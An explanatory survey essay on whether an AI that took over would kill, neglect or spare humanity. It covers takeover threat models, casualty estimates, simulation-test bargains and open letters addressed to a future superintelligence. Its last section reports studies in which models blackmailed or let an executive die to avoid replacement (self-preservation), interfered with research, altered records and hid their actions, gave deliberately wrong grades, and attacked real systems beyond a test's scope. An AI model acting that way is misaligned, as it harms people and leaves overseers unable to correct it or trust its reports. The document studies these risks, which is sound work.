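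In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) accepts some of the pessimists' strongest assumptions but argues that an acquisitive superintelligence would still not take everything. If there were several superintelligences and people could flee from one to another, competition would limit how badly each treated them. If there were only one, it would benefit from whatever people produced, so it would tax them, as a rational dictator would, instead of ruining them. If it had no long-term interest in people, they could threaten to withhold future output, which would give it a reason to trade.

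Thompson says people are worse off in each successive case. All three cases also require people to produce something that the superintelligence wants and can't get with fewer resources by replacing them. His argument therefore weakens as AI systems stop needing human work.

### Fuel and future rivals

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives two more reasons why an indifferent AI wouldn't leave people alone. One is that living things can be burned as fuel. He recalls that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years. For land, that looks roughly right. But all living things contain around 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release about 2 × 10²² joules, which the Sun gives off in about 50 millionths of a second.

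But an indifferent agent could take both. Like the agent that covers a region with solar panels, it would only need to check that collecting the fuel yields more energy than it uses. Soares adds that getting energy sooner might let the agent launch its space probes sooner, and so reach some galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

The other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a threat even if the people themselves are not. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them all forever, particularly since they would try to evade it.

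Carl Shulman, who had argued alongside Fox in 2010 that intelligence doesn't imply benevolence, thought the monitoring would be easy because, once an AI had enough robots, several artificial guards for each person would use little energy compared with the people themselves. That is plausible for an AI that controls the solar system, but one that has just seized power might not have the robots yet.

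Matthew Barnett, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, argued that if people's atoms and sunlight are worth so little to an AI, then even a small drawback to killing them would outweigh the gain. Victims fight back, and other AIs might stop trusting an AI that kills its neighbours. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but it has no reason to, because it would lose more than it gained.

Barnett's critics replied that an AI with advanced enough technology could kill everyone before anybody could resist, and so would lose almost nothing in the attack. But it would also gain almost nothing, and nobody knows whether the loss or the gain would be smaller. When the practical reasons for and against are so close, even a very weak preference about people could determine what the AI does.

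### How much concern is enough

Christiano made this point in reply to Soares's essay. He wanted the discussion to be quantitative, and guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Because this gain is so small, he argued, even tiny preferences for or against human survival would outweigh it.

Christiano thinks an AI could easily have such preferences. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on honouring gods that most people don't believe in. A mind with messy preferences might well care a little about the civilisation that built it. Christiano could see someone putting the chance of this as low as 50%, but not 10%.

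An AI with many messy preferences is more likely to have at least one that is kind to humans. If it had 1,000 independent preferences, each with a 0.5% chance of favouring human survival, the chance that at least one did would be over 99%. Real preferences wouldn't be independent, though, since the same training produces them all. The same reasoning also applies to preferences that would be bad for people. Christiano himself mentions that an AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or might not like humans very much.

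Turchin imagined a space station for all of humanity that would use about 10⁻¹¹ of the inner solar system's easily available solid matter, which is within Christiano's range. This figure measures the matter needed to house people, although Turchin calls it the price of human atoms. He allows ten tonnes of station per person, compared with about fifty on the International Space Station by his figures. People's bodies weigh only around 400 million tonnes in total, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the same matter.

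These prices don't all measure the same thing, so it helps to put them side by side:

| What the agent spares | What it gives up | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | The Sun's output |
| Everyone, in space stations | About 10⁻¹¹ | Easily available solid matter in the inner solar system |
| The atoms in human bodies | About 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | The same matter |
| The Earth itself | About half | The same matter |
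| People, while industry expands | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² | Everything the agent could ever reach |

The figure for sunlight excludes the planet itself, which would be by far the largest loss to an agent that wanted to build with rock. An agent that cared slightly about people might therefore move them into space stations and take the Earth apart. One that expected to control many galaxies would lose very little by letting them keep the planet, as long as it was patient enough to get its building material elsewhere.

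It also matters what "slight" means. A reader of Greenblatt's notes on takeover imagined someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. Given the choice, that person buys the peach every time, rather than buying an apple 1% of the time. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, but never save anyone because it always had a better use for the resources. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of everything. That would be enough, but it is a stronger claim about the AI than that it would rather people existed.

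Before Christiano replied, Soares had already addressed the hope that an AI would care slightly about people, at the end of his essay. He wrote that getting an AI to care a little, and to keep caring once it becomes superintelligent, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, which is the problem of getting an AI to want what people intend. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why by distinguishing an AI that has all of people's values at a low weight from one that has only some of them. The first would give people a small but pleasant part of the universe, while the second might give them something horrible, because the missing values could be essential.

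They imagine an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, so that one person could end the world by wishing for it. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

Christiano had already objected that arguments like this make caring sound stranger than it is. In another of the 2023 exchanges, he argued that most people who were trying to help a weaker creature would try something else if they saw that it hated their help. They could avoid killing it without having a full theory of what was good for it. Soares answered that people often endorse each step of a path that ruins them, as teenagers might if someone gave them the power to make their opinions permanent. But after hearing Christiano's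 argument, Soares leaned somewhat more towards thinking that an AI with random drives might keep the people who already exist alive and warp them, instead of killing them.

Christiano is more convincing on whether humans would survive. Not wanting to kill people is a much simpler preference than wanting their lives to go well, so an AI is more likely to acquire it by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares are more convincing on what kind of life the survivors would have. An AI that wanted people to exist but cared about nothing else in their lives would have no reason to let them stay free, or even recognisably human.

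### Deaths through neglect

Christiano considers pollution from rapid industrial growth a much more important danger than a shell around the Sun. The agent would build the shell late, when it was already immensely powerful, but its factories could ruin the Earth's climate long before that.

An AI's industry could overheat the Earth through its waste heat alone. People now use about 20 trillion watts of power, roughly a six-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If an AI's industry started at that level and doubled its power use every year, after ten years it would release heat equal to about a sixth of that sunlight. By the simplest calculation, which ignores changes in clouds and ice, the planet would warm by more than 10 degrees Celsius. A few more doublings would make most of the planet unlivable.

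Solar panels on the ground would add less heat than other power sources because they use light that already reaches the Earth. But *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) points out that panels can make the surface darker, so it absorbs more sunlight. An AI that wanted more power than the Earth's sunlight could provide would have to bring in more light from space, and that would heat the planet too.

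An AI could save people from this by building them shelters or by moving its industry into space first. Either way, it would mainly lose time. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by more like a month than a year, and Greenblatt gives a similar figure for keeping people alive. The universe's expansion takes billions of years to carry galaxies out of reach, so a patient agent that waited a year would lose something like one part in five billion of what it could have had, and a twelfth of that if it waited a month.

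An AI could care enough about people to accept this loss and still let them die. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research describe several ways this could happen, including impatience. If an AI values anything it gets a year from now 10% less than the same thing today, it loses almost 1% of everything it wants from a month's delay, hundreds of millions of times more than the patient agent loses. Slight concern for people wouldn't be nearly enough to make it accept that. But Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would also be less interested in a long campaign to seize power and more willing to accept a deal from humans.

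A race between AIs would have a similar effect. Imagine two AIs of equal size, each doubling its industry every month and expecting to end up with resources in proportion to its size. If one stops for a month to build shelters, it will be half as large as the other when it starts again, and its share of the total will fall from half to a third. Together they lose almost nothing, because one gains what the other gives up. They could avoid this by agreeing to stop at the same time, but each would have to trust the other to do so. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

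These two cases differ from ordinary negligence, because the AI weighs human lives correctly by its own standards and decides that saving them would mean giving up too much. A purer case of negligence is an AI that would gladly make the sacrifice but never gets round to it. It might also miscalculate and, for instance, finish the shelters a month after people needed them. Greater intelligence should make such mistakes rarer, but an agent transforming a whole planet might have billions of small priorities, and people's survival would depend on its remembering one of them.

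### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt's estimate, that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average and everyone about a quarter of the time, comes from combining several guesses. The first is an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive, either because it cared or because somebody else, such as aliens, would pay it to. Greenblatt then puts the chance that a slight motivation isn't enough at 20%, for reasons like impatience and races, and lowers this to 15% because the AI's motivation might turn out to be strong. That gives

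0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72,

which leaves a 28% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. Greenblatt reduces this to about 25% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

The notes cover the other two causes more briefly. The AI might kill people because doing so helps it seize or keep power, or because it wants them dead or changed beyond recognition.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance that everyone dies | Average share of people killed |
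|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | Not given | 5% | 25% |
| An active wish to kill | 8% | 4% | Not given |

If the three causes are independent, the chance that none of them kills everyone is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 78%. That leaves about a 22% chance of extinction, which Greenblatt rounds up to 25%.

In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. The figures in the table roughly bear this out. When there are survivors, expansion kills about 16% of people on average and the takeover about 21%. An active wish to kill adds perhaps 3%. The share who escape all three is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or 64%, so 36% die. Average deaths overall are then

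0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

The estimate is consistent, but it depends heavily on the 85%. One reader who accepted the same basic argument thought the chance that an AI would care even a little was no more than 10–15%. Putting 12% into the first calculation gives 0.12 × 0.85 ≈ 0.10, so expansion would kill a large share of humanity about 90% of the time. Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would be kind enough by itself, without payment from anyone, at roughly 50%, which lowers that figure to a little under 60%. Most of the disagreement about how many people would die therefore comes from disagreement about how likely an AI is to care even slightly about humans.

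Yudkowsky and Soares are at the pessimistic end. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They add that their book's title doesn't express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison but whom a doctor might conceivably save.

Another of Greenblatt's readers expected superintelligence to kill either few people or nearly everyone. The reader gave a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo. Conditional on takeover, the reader put the expected death toll at about 89% of people.

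It would be easy to set the 29% beside Greenblatt's 25% and conclude that the two nearly agree about extinction. But the reader's first three figures cover every outcome, including those in which AI never takes over, while all of Greenblatt's assume a takeover. The 89% is the only one of the reader's figures that does. It seems to come from counting just the two deadly categories as takeovers. If half of all people die on average in the middle category, then

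(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89.

By the same method, the chance of extinction or a tiny remnant after a takeover is 29 ÷ 37, or 78%, about three times Greenblatt's figure for extinction. Part of that gap arises because Greenblatt would also count an AI that seized power without killing anyone as a takeover. If ten of the reader's 63 percentage points were bloodless takeovers, the 89% would fall to about 70%.

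The reader has reasons for expecting the extremes. People whose oceans were about to boil would fight, so they would either stop the AI early or give it a motive to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids hold deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. About half of fatal airliner accidents kill everyone on board. The argument that people would fight is a good reply to the idea that an AI might accidentally kill billions of people while the rest looked on. The argument about sudden failure is less convincing, since pandemics and genocides have usually killed an intermediate share of the populations they struck. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, even though nobody had an effective treatment.

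All these numbers are judgements that can't be checked against past cases, because no AI takeover has happened. Multiplying guesses together doesn't make them more reliable. People also revise their estimates by large amounts. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later cut it to about 20%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the complaint that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

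Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and doubts that the difference between a takeover killing 25% of people and one killing 90% should much affect what anyone does. Christiano likewise says that the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. A team at the research organisation RAND set such forecasts aside because it distrusted them. One member wrote in Scientific American that the team instead studied how an AI could physically kill everyone, without trying to find out whether it would want to.

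## An open letter asking a superintelligence to spare humanity

In 2023 the economist James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller wrote an open letter to a future superintelligence. They assumed it would neither love nor hate people, so they tried to give it selfish reasons to let humanity live. Some of these reasons, such as option value and the difficulty of bringing people back, would apply even to an AI that was alone in the universe. Others depend on someone else who might reward the AI for sparing people or punish it for killing them.

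The letter builds on Turchin's 2021 message. He expects any AI trying to improve itself to read what people have written about AI, and he worries that much of that writing explains how an AI could deceive its owners and take over the world. He wanted to give it something safer to read. He wrote mainly for a Young AI, since a mature superintelligence could presumably think of all his arguments on its own. He asks for a millionth of the AI's resources, which would still be the energy of 100,000 stars if the AI controlled the galaxy. He guesses that publishing the message raised humanity's chance of survival by about 1%.

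One reader compared the 2023 letter to arguing with a steel rolling machine that has already caught your arm. Unlike the machine, an AI that plans might change its plan if it learned that it would lose something by killing people. The letter could help if it contained a good reason that the AI would otherwise have missed, or if training on it changed what the AI wanted.

### A reputation for respecting property

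If there are several powerful AIs, they may want to trade, and trade works better when everyone respects property. Miller and his co-authors argue that if one AI killed people and took their possessions, the others would see it as a thief and be less willing to trade with it. They apply similar reasoning to AIs that the superintelligence builds. As it spread through space, it would have to let distant AIs act on their own, since no message travels faster than light, and some might turn against it. By sparing its own creators, it could help establish a custom of sparing creators that would protect it too.

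In a forum reply written from the viewpoint of an indifferent AI, a commenter asks why killing humans would make other indifferent AIs trust it less. They would care instead about whether it kept its agreements with agents like them. For example, British investors kept buying American bonds in the 1830s while the United States forced Native American nations off land that treaties had guaranteed them. Lending dried up in the early 1840s, after several states stopped paying their bondholders.

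*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that people couldn't punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. The argument about offshoots has a similar weakness, because an offshoot would need its own reason to follow the custom, and its parent's kindness to humans doesn't provide one. A counter-letter giving reasons for an AI not to preserve humanity adds that an AI might be one large network instead of many individuals. If it had no trading partners, it would have no use for a reputation.

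### The chance of being tested

In 2007 Rolf Nelson promised on an internet mailing list that if people ever built a friendly AI, he would have it simulate the rogue AIs they might have built instead. It would switch off any that destroyed the simulated humanity. A rogue AI in the real world could then never be sure it wasn't in one of Nelson's simulations.

The 2023 letter uses Bostrom's simulation argument to make this seem more likely. If advanced civilisations run huge numbers of simulations of their past, most minds that seem to be living in that past are in a simulation. Miller and his co-authors note that people already enjoy games set in historically important times, and that the arrival of superintelligence might be the most important of all.

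Turchin roughly estimates a 50% chance that the AI is in a simulation, a 10% chance that such a simulation is testing its behaviour, and a 10% chance that the test is about how it treats its creators. Multiplied together, these give a 0.5% chance that the AI is facing such a test. If failing the test means losing everything, the AI should be willing to give up as much as 0.5% of its resources to pass, which is 5,000 times the millionth he asks for.

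More generally, let *q* be the chance that the agent is in a test, *R* what it gains by passing, and *C* the sparing cost. It pays *C* only if the world is real, since giving up simulated matter loses it nothing outside the simulation. So it spares people if

*qR* > (1 − *q*)*C*,

which means that *q* has to be more than *C* ÷ (*R* + *C*).

| What sparing people uses up | What the agent gains by passing | Chance of a test needed |
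|---|---|---|
| A millionth of its resources | All its resources | More than 1 in a million |
| The Earth's share of sunlight | All the Sun's output | More than 1 in 2.2 billion |
| One planet | Ten planets | More than 1 in 11 |
| One planet | Nothing it values | No chance is enough |

The first two rows show why the argument appeals to people who think sparing humanity would take very little. But a tiny *C* helps only if *R* is much larger. Turchin's 0.5% is more than enough for the first two rows and far too low for the third, where the agent would on average gain 0.05 planets and lose 0.995. At that probability, the testers would have to offer more than 199 planets for each one the agent gave up.

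The last row comes from Donald Hobson's objection to an early version of Turchin's message. Hobson argued that an AI that wants real paperclips has no use for simulated ones, so it should act as if the world is real, because its actions matter only if it is. Turchin replies that developers might test a copy of an AI before releasing it, in which case passing the test would lead to real power. The AI would then have a good reason to behave well until its release, and afterwards for as long as it suspected that the release was part of the test.

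### Reasons to ignore the test

In an essay two years before the proposal discussed below, Soares asked why simulators would reward an AI for being kind to humans. They might equally reward it for pursuing its own goals skilfully, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody will give the AI ten planets for sparing people and a 5% chance that somebody will give it ten for using every resource it can reach. These possible rewards cancel out, so the only remaining consideration is the planet the AI would lose by sparing people if its world is real.

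Turchin thinks the offers don't cancel out, because an AI that spares people can still kill them later. According to the forum reply, this might not protect people for long, because its hypothetical AI would settle on the best strategy as soon as it was powerful enough to work one out.

An agent might also ignore very small probabilities. If it didn't, anyone, including someone who wanted humanity dead, could control it by inventing a large enough reward. Turchin replies that the chance of being in a simulation is not small, but the relevant chance is that of being in a simulation that tests for kindness, which he puts at only 0.5%. Some of his other reasons are much less likely. For example, he gives no more than a 0.1% chance that the universe needs human consciousness to go on existing.

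The counter-letter also rejects the bet on the grounds that an AI that obeys imaginary testers will never be free, while one that takes the risk might be. This could persuade an AI that valued freedom above everything else, but a paperclip maximiser would still decide by comparing the expected payoffs.

Soares also thinks a superintelligence could tell when it had reached the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run. The AI might check by solving problems that take enormous computation but have answers that are easy to verify, such as factoring a very large number. It could also make some clever stock trades and see whether the market reacted as real people would. Turchin suggests nesting the simulations, so that an AI that escaped from one couldn't be sure it wasn't in another. He also lists hints that our own world is simulated,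 such as the Sun and Moon looking the same size in the sky, but people who look for coincidences would find some in a real world too.

### An offer from people who succeeded

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) tries to repair the argument by specifying who would run the tests and what they would offer in return. He imagines that humanity builds a superintelligence that shares human values, then settles much of the universe. Humanity's descendants simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI and watch what happens when an unfriendly AI takes over.

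To pass, the AI has to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and change its own code so that it will never harm them. It has to make this change before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether its world is real. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it fails, it can expect at most a computer to run on.

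This deals with Hobson's objection, because the planets are real. It also weakens Soares's point about detection, since the simulators would have the resources of many galaxies and the AI would have to decide while still young. An unfriendly AI in our world would face the same choice. If it changed its code and later worked out that nobody had been testing it, people would still be safe.

Soares objected that some versions of the simulation argument amount to threats, and that a sensible agent ignores threats because giving in would invite more of them. Turchin's message includes threats, such as that an AI that fails will get the worst possible outcome by its own standards. Matolcsi agrees with Soares that nobody should make such threats, so he offers only rewards.

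He would give the AI ten planets if it left everyone alone, and fewer the more people it killed while taking over. He would give it two if it left only some humans alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran conscious copies of them on a computer.

These rewards could lead an AI to choose the copies. If leaving people on the real Earth means giving up one planet, running copies uses almost no resources, and the AI estimates a 10% chance that it is in a test, then sparing living people gains it 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 planets on average, while copying them gains it 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Sparing living people is the better choice only if the chance of a test is more than one in nine. Matolcsi could change this by offering more for living people, and he says that ten is a made-up number.

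He accepts that the AI might lose more from delay than from giving up the Earth. He estimates that if other civilisations are expanding towards us, an AI that waits a year could lose up to a hundred-millionth of everything it could reach. He thinks humanity would offer about a ten-millionth of its own resources in return, because enough people would want to save their friends and families.

It is less clear that people would keep the promise once they were safe. One commenter compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all the money they ever earn on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that if the child had promised only a hundred-millionth of their fortune, a rich adult would probably pay. Another commenter said that an unfriendly AI that had won could also run simulations, to reassure its younger self that it could safely ignore people. Matolcsi thinks such an AI would struggle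 to outbid humans, because some people would give many planets to save one Earth, whereas an AI that valued all planets equally would not.

Even if Matolcsi's plan worked, an AI racing to take over the world might kill billions of people if that improved its chances, because it would value the whole universe far more than the planets it lost as a penalty. Matolcsi doesn't present the plan as a sure defence, and he still thinks building such an AI would be a terrible idea.

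### Whether anyone could afford to pay

Soares's essay mainly argued against the hope that good decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, would make a superintelligence treat people well. Turchin bases one such hope on a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert who can pay for a lift only after reaching town, when the traveller no longer needs to. If the driver can tell who will pay, the traveller does better by being someone who will. Turchin compares the AI to the traveller, and thinks it should be kind to people in return for their bringing it into existence.

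The traveller in this comparison has a reason to be honest only because the driver would leave a cheat behind. An AI would have a similar reason only if people could tell a real commitment from a pretence. Soares thinks that if they understood the AI's mind well enough for that, they could probably build a friendly AI and wouldn't need the deal.

Matolcsi's plan doesn't need people in our world to read the AI's mind, because the AI's reward comes from people who succeeded elsewhere. In the comments on the plan, Soares doubted that those people would have the resources for it. He was using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which reality keeps splitting into branches where chance events turn out differently. Someone who is 50% sure that humanity will survive needn't think that it survives in half of the branches. You might be 50% sure that the trillionth digit of pi is even,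 but it is the same digit in every branch.

If survival is as unlikely as winning 75 coin tosses in a row, people survive in only about one branch in 4 × 10²². Soares reckons that the survivors would then struggle to secure a single star for everyone else, even if they traded away everything they had.

Matolcsi replied that small accidents change a great deal over a few decades, including who is born, and that the survivors' history could have split from ours up to 200 years ago. Soares agreed that 75 tosses would very likely be enough if the tosses began 50 years ago. But survivors whose history split from ours that early would have far more doomed worlds to rescue and less reason to choose this one.

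While the two were trying to agree on terms for a bet, Soares withdrew his argument that the survivors couldn't work out which AIs to trade with. He accepted that they could look for real alien species in their own region that were about to build an unfriendly AI, and make the offer there. Soares still thinks this amounts to an AI selling its creators to whichever aliens will buy them. Some buyers might want to give humans a good life and others might want them for their own purposes, so he expects any future that people got this way to be weird rather than nice.

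Soares and Matolcsi agree that an indifferent AI would spare people only if it gained something, but they disagree about whether enough buyers would pay for people to live freely on Earth.

### Aliens and the cosmic host

The 2023 letter suggests several reasons why aliens might care what happens to humans. They might already be watching Earth or have picked up its radio signals. They might not trust an AI that had killed its makers. They could also be our distant relatives, if life began on one planet and spread to others. The counter-letter replies that most advanced aliens are probably machines too, so the AI could look for allies among them. Turchin admits that any aliens watching Earth don't seem to care about individual human lives, since they let people die every day.

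*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) takes a more general approach. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have preferences or agreements that prevail across the whole of existence. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the people running our simulation, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists because there are so many ways one could exist. For example, an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

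The host might have norms, and might influence places it can't reach. Suppose an AI here values paperclips wherever they exist, including in a distant region that the host controls. The host could predict whether such an AI would follow its norms, and make some paperclips if it predicted that the AI would. The AI would then have a reason to follow the norms, even though the two could never communicate.

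Bostrom doesn't say that these norms would protect humans. His advice is mostly for people, who he thinks should be humble and build a superintelligence that respects the host's norms. He warns that caring only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth may be "objectionable and unwise". The host might want people to build a superintelligence because the AI would understand the norms better than they do, and might prefer one whose goals took few resources to satisfy. But Bostrom also considers the possibility that the host is mostly AIs that escaped their makers' control. If such AIs usually end up with the same goal, the host might be pleased to see an AI escape human control here too.

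### What an observer would check

Even an observer who wanted humans preserved might not secure them a good life. The counter-letter accepts some of the reasons for keeping people but argues a few thousand would be enough. It recommends housing them in a space station where the AI could shut off life support if they caused trouble, and suggests ruining the Earth's biosphere so nobody could rebuild there. Soares thinks an AI might just store scans of people's brains in case it met aliens who would pay for them.

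Turchin expects that an AI keeping people for trade would not torture them, since that would ruin the trade. That depends on whether the buyer cares how people are treated. A reader of the 2023 letter worried that such arguments could save people from extinction but leave them with lives not worth living. Miller and his co-authors do ask for conditions at least as good as today's, but an AI that kept people only to satisfy an observer would provide whatever the observer checked. If the observer only counted survivors, the AI could satisfy it by keeping people in a crowded prison.

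## What tests of current AI models show about hostility and disregard for life

Researchers can't yet observe how a superintelligence treats people, but they can test current AI systems. They have put language models in situations where hurting someone would serve a goal, made them choose between lives, and checked whether training on an unrelated task changed how the models talked about humans.

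The same harmful act can come from different attitudes. It suggests hostility if the model had nothing to gain from it, and disregard if it served some other goal. That disregard could be indifference or negligence, and an outside observer often can't tell which.

### The executive in the server room

In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues of 16 models from several developers. They had each model handle email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model's instructions gave it a goal, such as making American industry more competitive. It then read that an executive was about to replace it with a model that had a different goal. Other emails revealed that the executive was having an affair.

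Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive called off the replacement. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported the highest figure, but the rates varied a lot:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
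| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% |

The last two figures aren't strictly comparable with the rest because the researchers adapted the scenario to those models.

In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the building's safety system had sent out an emergency alert. The model could cancel alerts, but its instructions said to do this only for false alarms. Most of the models tested were willing to cancel the alert and leave the executive to die.

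This looks like disregard rather than hostility. The models had something to gain, and the harmful behaviour almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. A model that hated the executive would still have had a reason to harm that person. Some models wrote in their reasoning that an action was unethical and then took it, so they seem to have given ethics some weight, but not enough to stop them.

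To spare the executive by letting the alert go through, a model also had to give up any chance of pursuing its goal, whereas a superintelligence might have to give up only a billionth of its resources to spare humanity. An agent with slight concern for people would fail Anthropic's test but could still leave them alive if that required giving up almost nothing. So the result is evidence against full concern in these models, but it provides little evidence about whether they have slight concern.

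When the researchers told models not to jeopardise human safety, among other instructions, blackmail and lethal behaviour became less common, but neither came close to disappearing.

The researchers acknowledged that the tests were contrived. They had put the threat, the secret and the means of acting on it in a handful of emails, and had removed most of the harmless options. A model trained on a lot of fiction might reasonably treat an affair mentioned early on as something it was meant to use. In a real company, there would be thousands of routine messages, and the model could contact someone for help.

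### Teaching models not to blackmail

Anthropic has since looked into why Claude behaved this way. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, and hardly any of it covered a model acting on its own with tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and doing what AIs in such stories tend to do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

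That finding is awkward for anyone who expects models to absorb kindness from human writing, which includes many stories about ruthless machines. It is also fairly good news, because training reduced the problem. Kutasov and colleagues started with a version of Claude that misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

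A much smaller set of examples worked equally well, even though the AI in them faced no temptation and only advised users about their own ethical dilemmas. In a separate experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have scored perfectly on Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests. But a perfect score means less if developers trained the model on something very similar to the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it then almost never blackmailed people. In situations very unlike those in that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, according to Kutasov and colleagues.

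In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch and a partly different team (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for new failures in 14 newer models. They describe several scenarios, none of them about killing anyone. In one, an AI company assigns the model to research that the model interprets as taking away an AI system's ability to withdraw its consent. In another, the founder of a failed startup asks for help with paperwork that hides a $35,000 payment to himself from the investors. The table gives results for six of the models, out of 20 runs each.

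| Model | Interfered with the research without permission | Altered company records to hide evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 17 |

Altering the records shows disregard for the investors, although it was the founder who wanted to cheat them. Interfering with the research looks more like concern, but for AI systems rather than people. Most models told the team what they had done, but Gemini 3.1 Pro hid it in 11 of its 19 cases. DeepSeek V4 sided with an AI in eight runs and helped deceive human investors in all 20.

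Claude models also departed from their instructions to support causes they favoured. Lynch and colleagues asked them to grade transcripts in which another Claude model had refused to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AIs. The grader only had to decide whether the other model had followed its instructions, and it plainly had not. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade 86% of the time when told that the correct grade would be used to discourage such refusals in future models, but only 17% of the time when told that the wrong grade would be used that way.

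A model that protects dissidents from surveillance is acting on its own idea of who deserves protection. Many people would sympathise with it, but such an agent won't necessarily put humans first. This was Pearce's worry about a benevolent superintelligence.

These rates shouldn't be used to rank models, because Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that would produce failures and tuned some of them against particular models. Twenty runs is also a small sample, so a model that never altered the records could still do so up to about 16% of the time, at 95% confidence.

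### A test that reached real people

In a July 2026 safety test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had left the internet connection on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one run, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a human rejected the code and that investigators found no real-world harm.

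AISI's researchers then rebuilt the situation in simulation to find out what the model had been thinking. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often used bad arguments to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

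This is hard to call hostility, since the model attacked people only because they were useful for its task. Disregard fits better, and more knowledge wouldn't fix it, because the model could identify who would get hurt when asked. Negligent people often behave like this. A late driver may decide that the road is probably empty, but would admit if asked that children sometimes cross it. Anthropic had already reported that Mythos 5 sometimes acted recklessly or destructively to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware of crossing a line.

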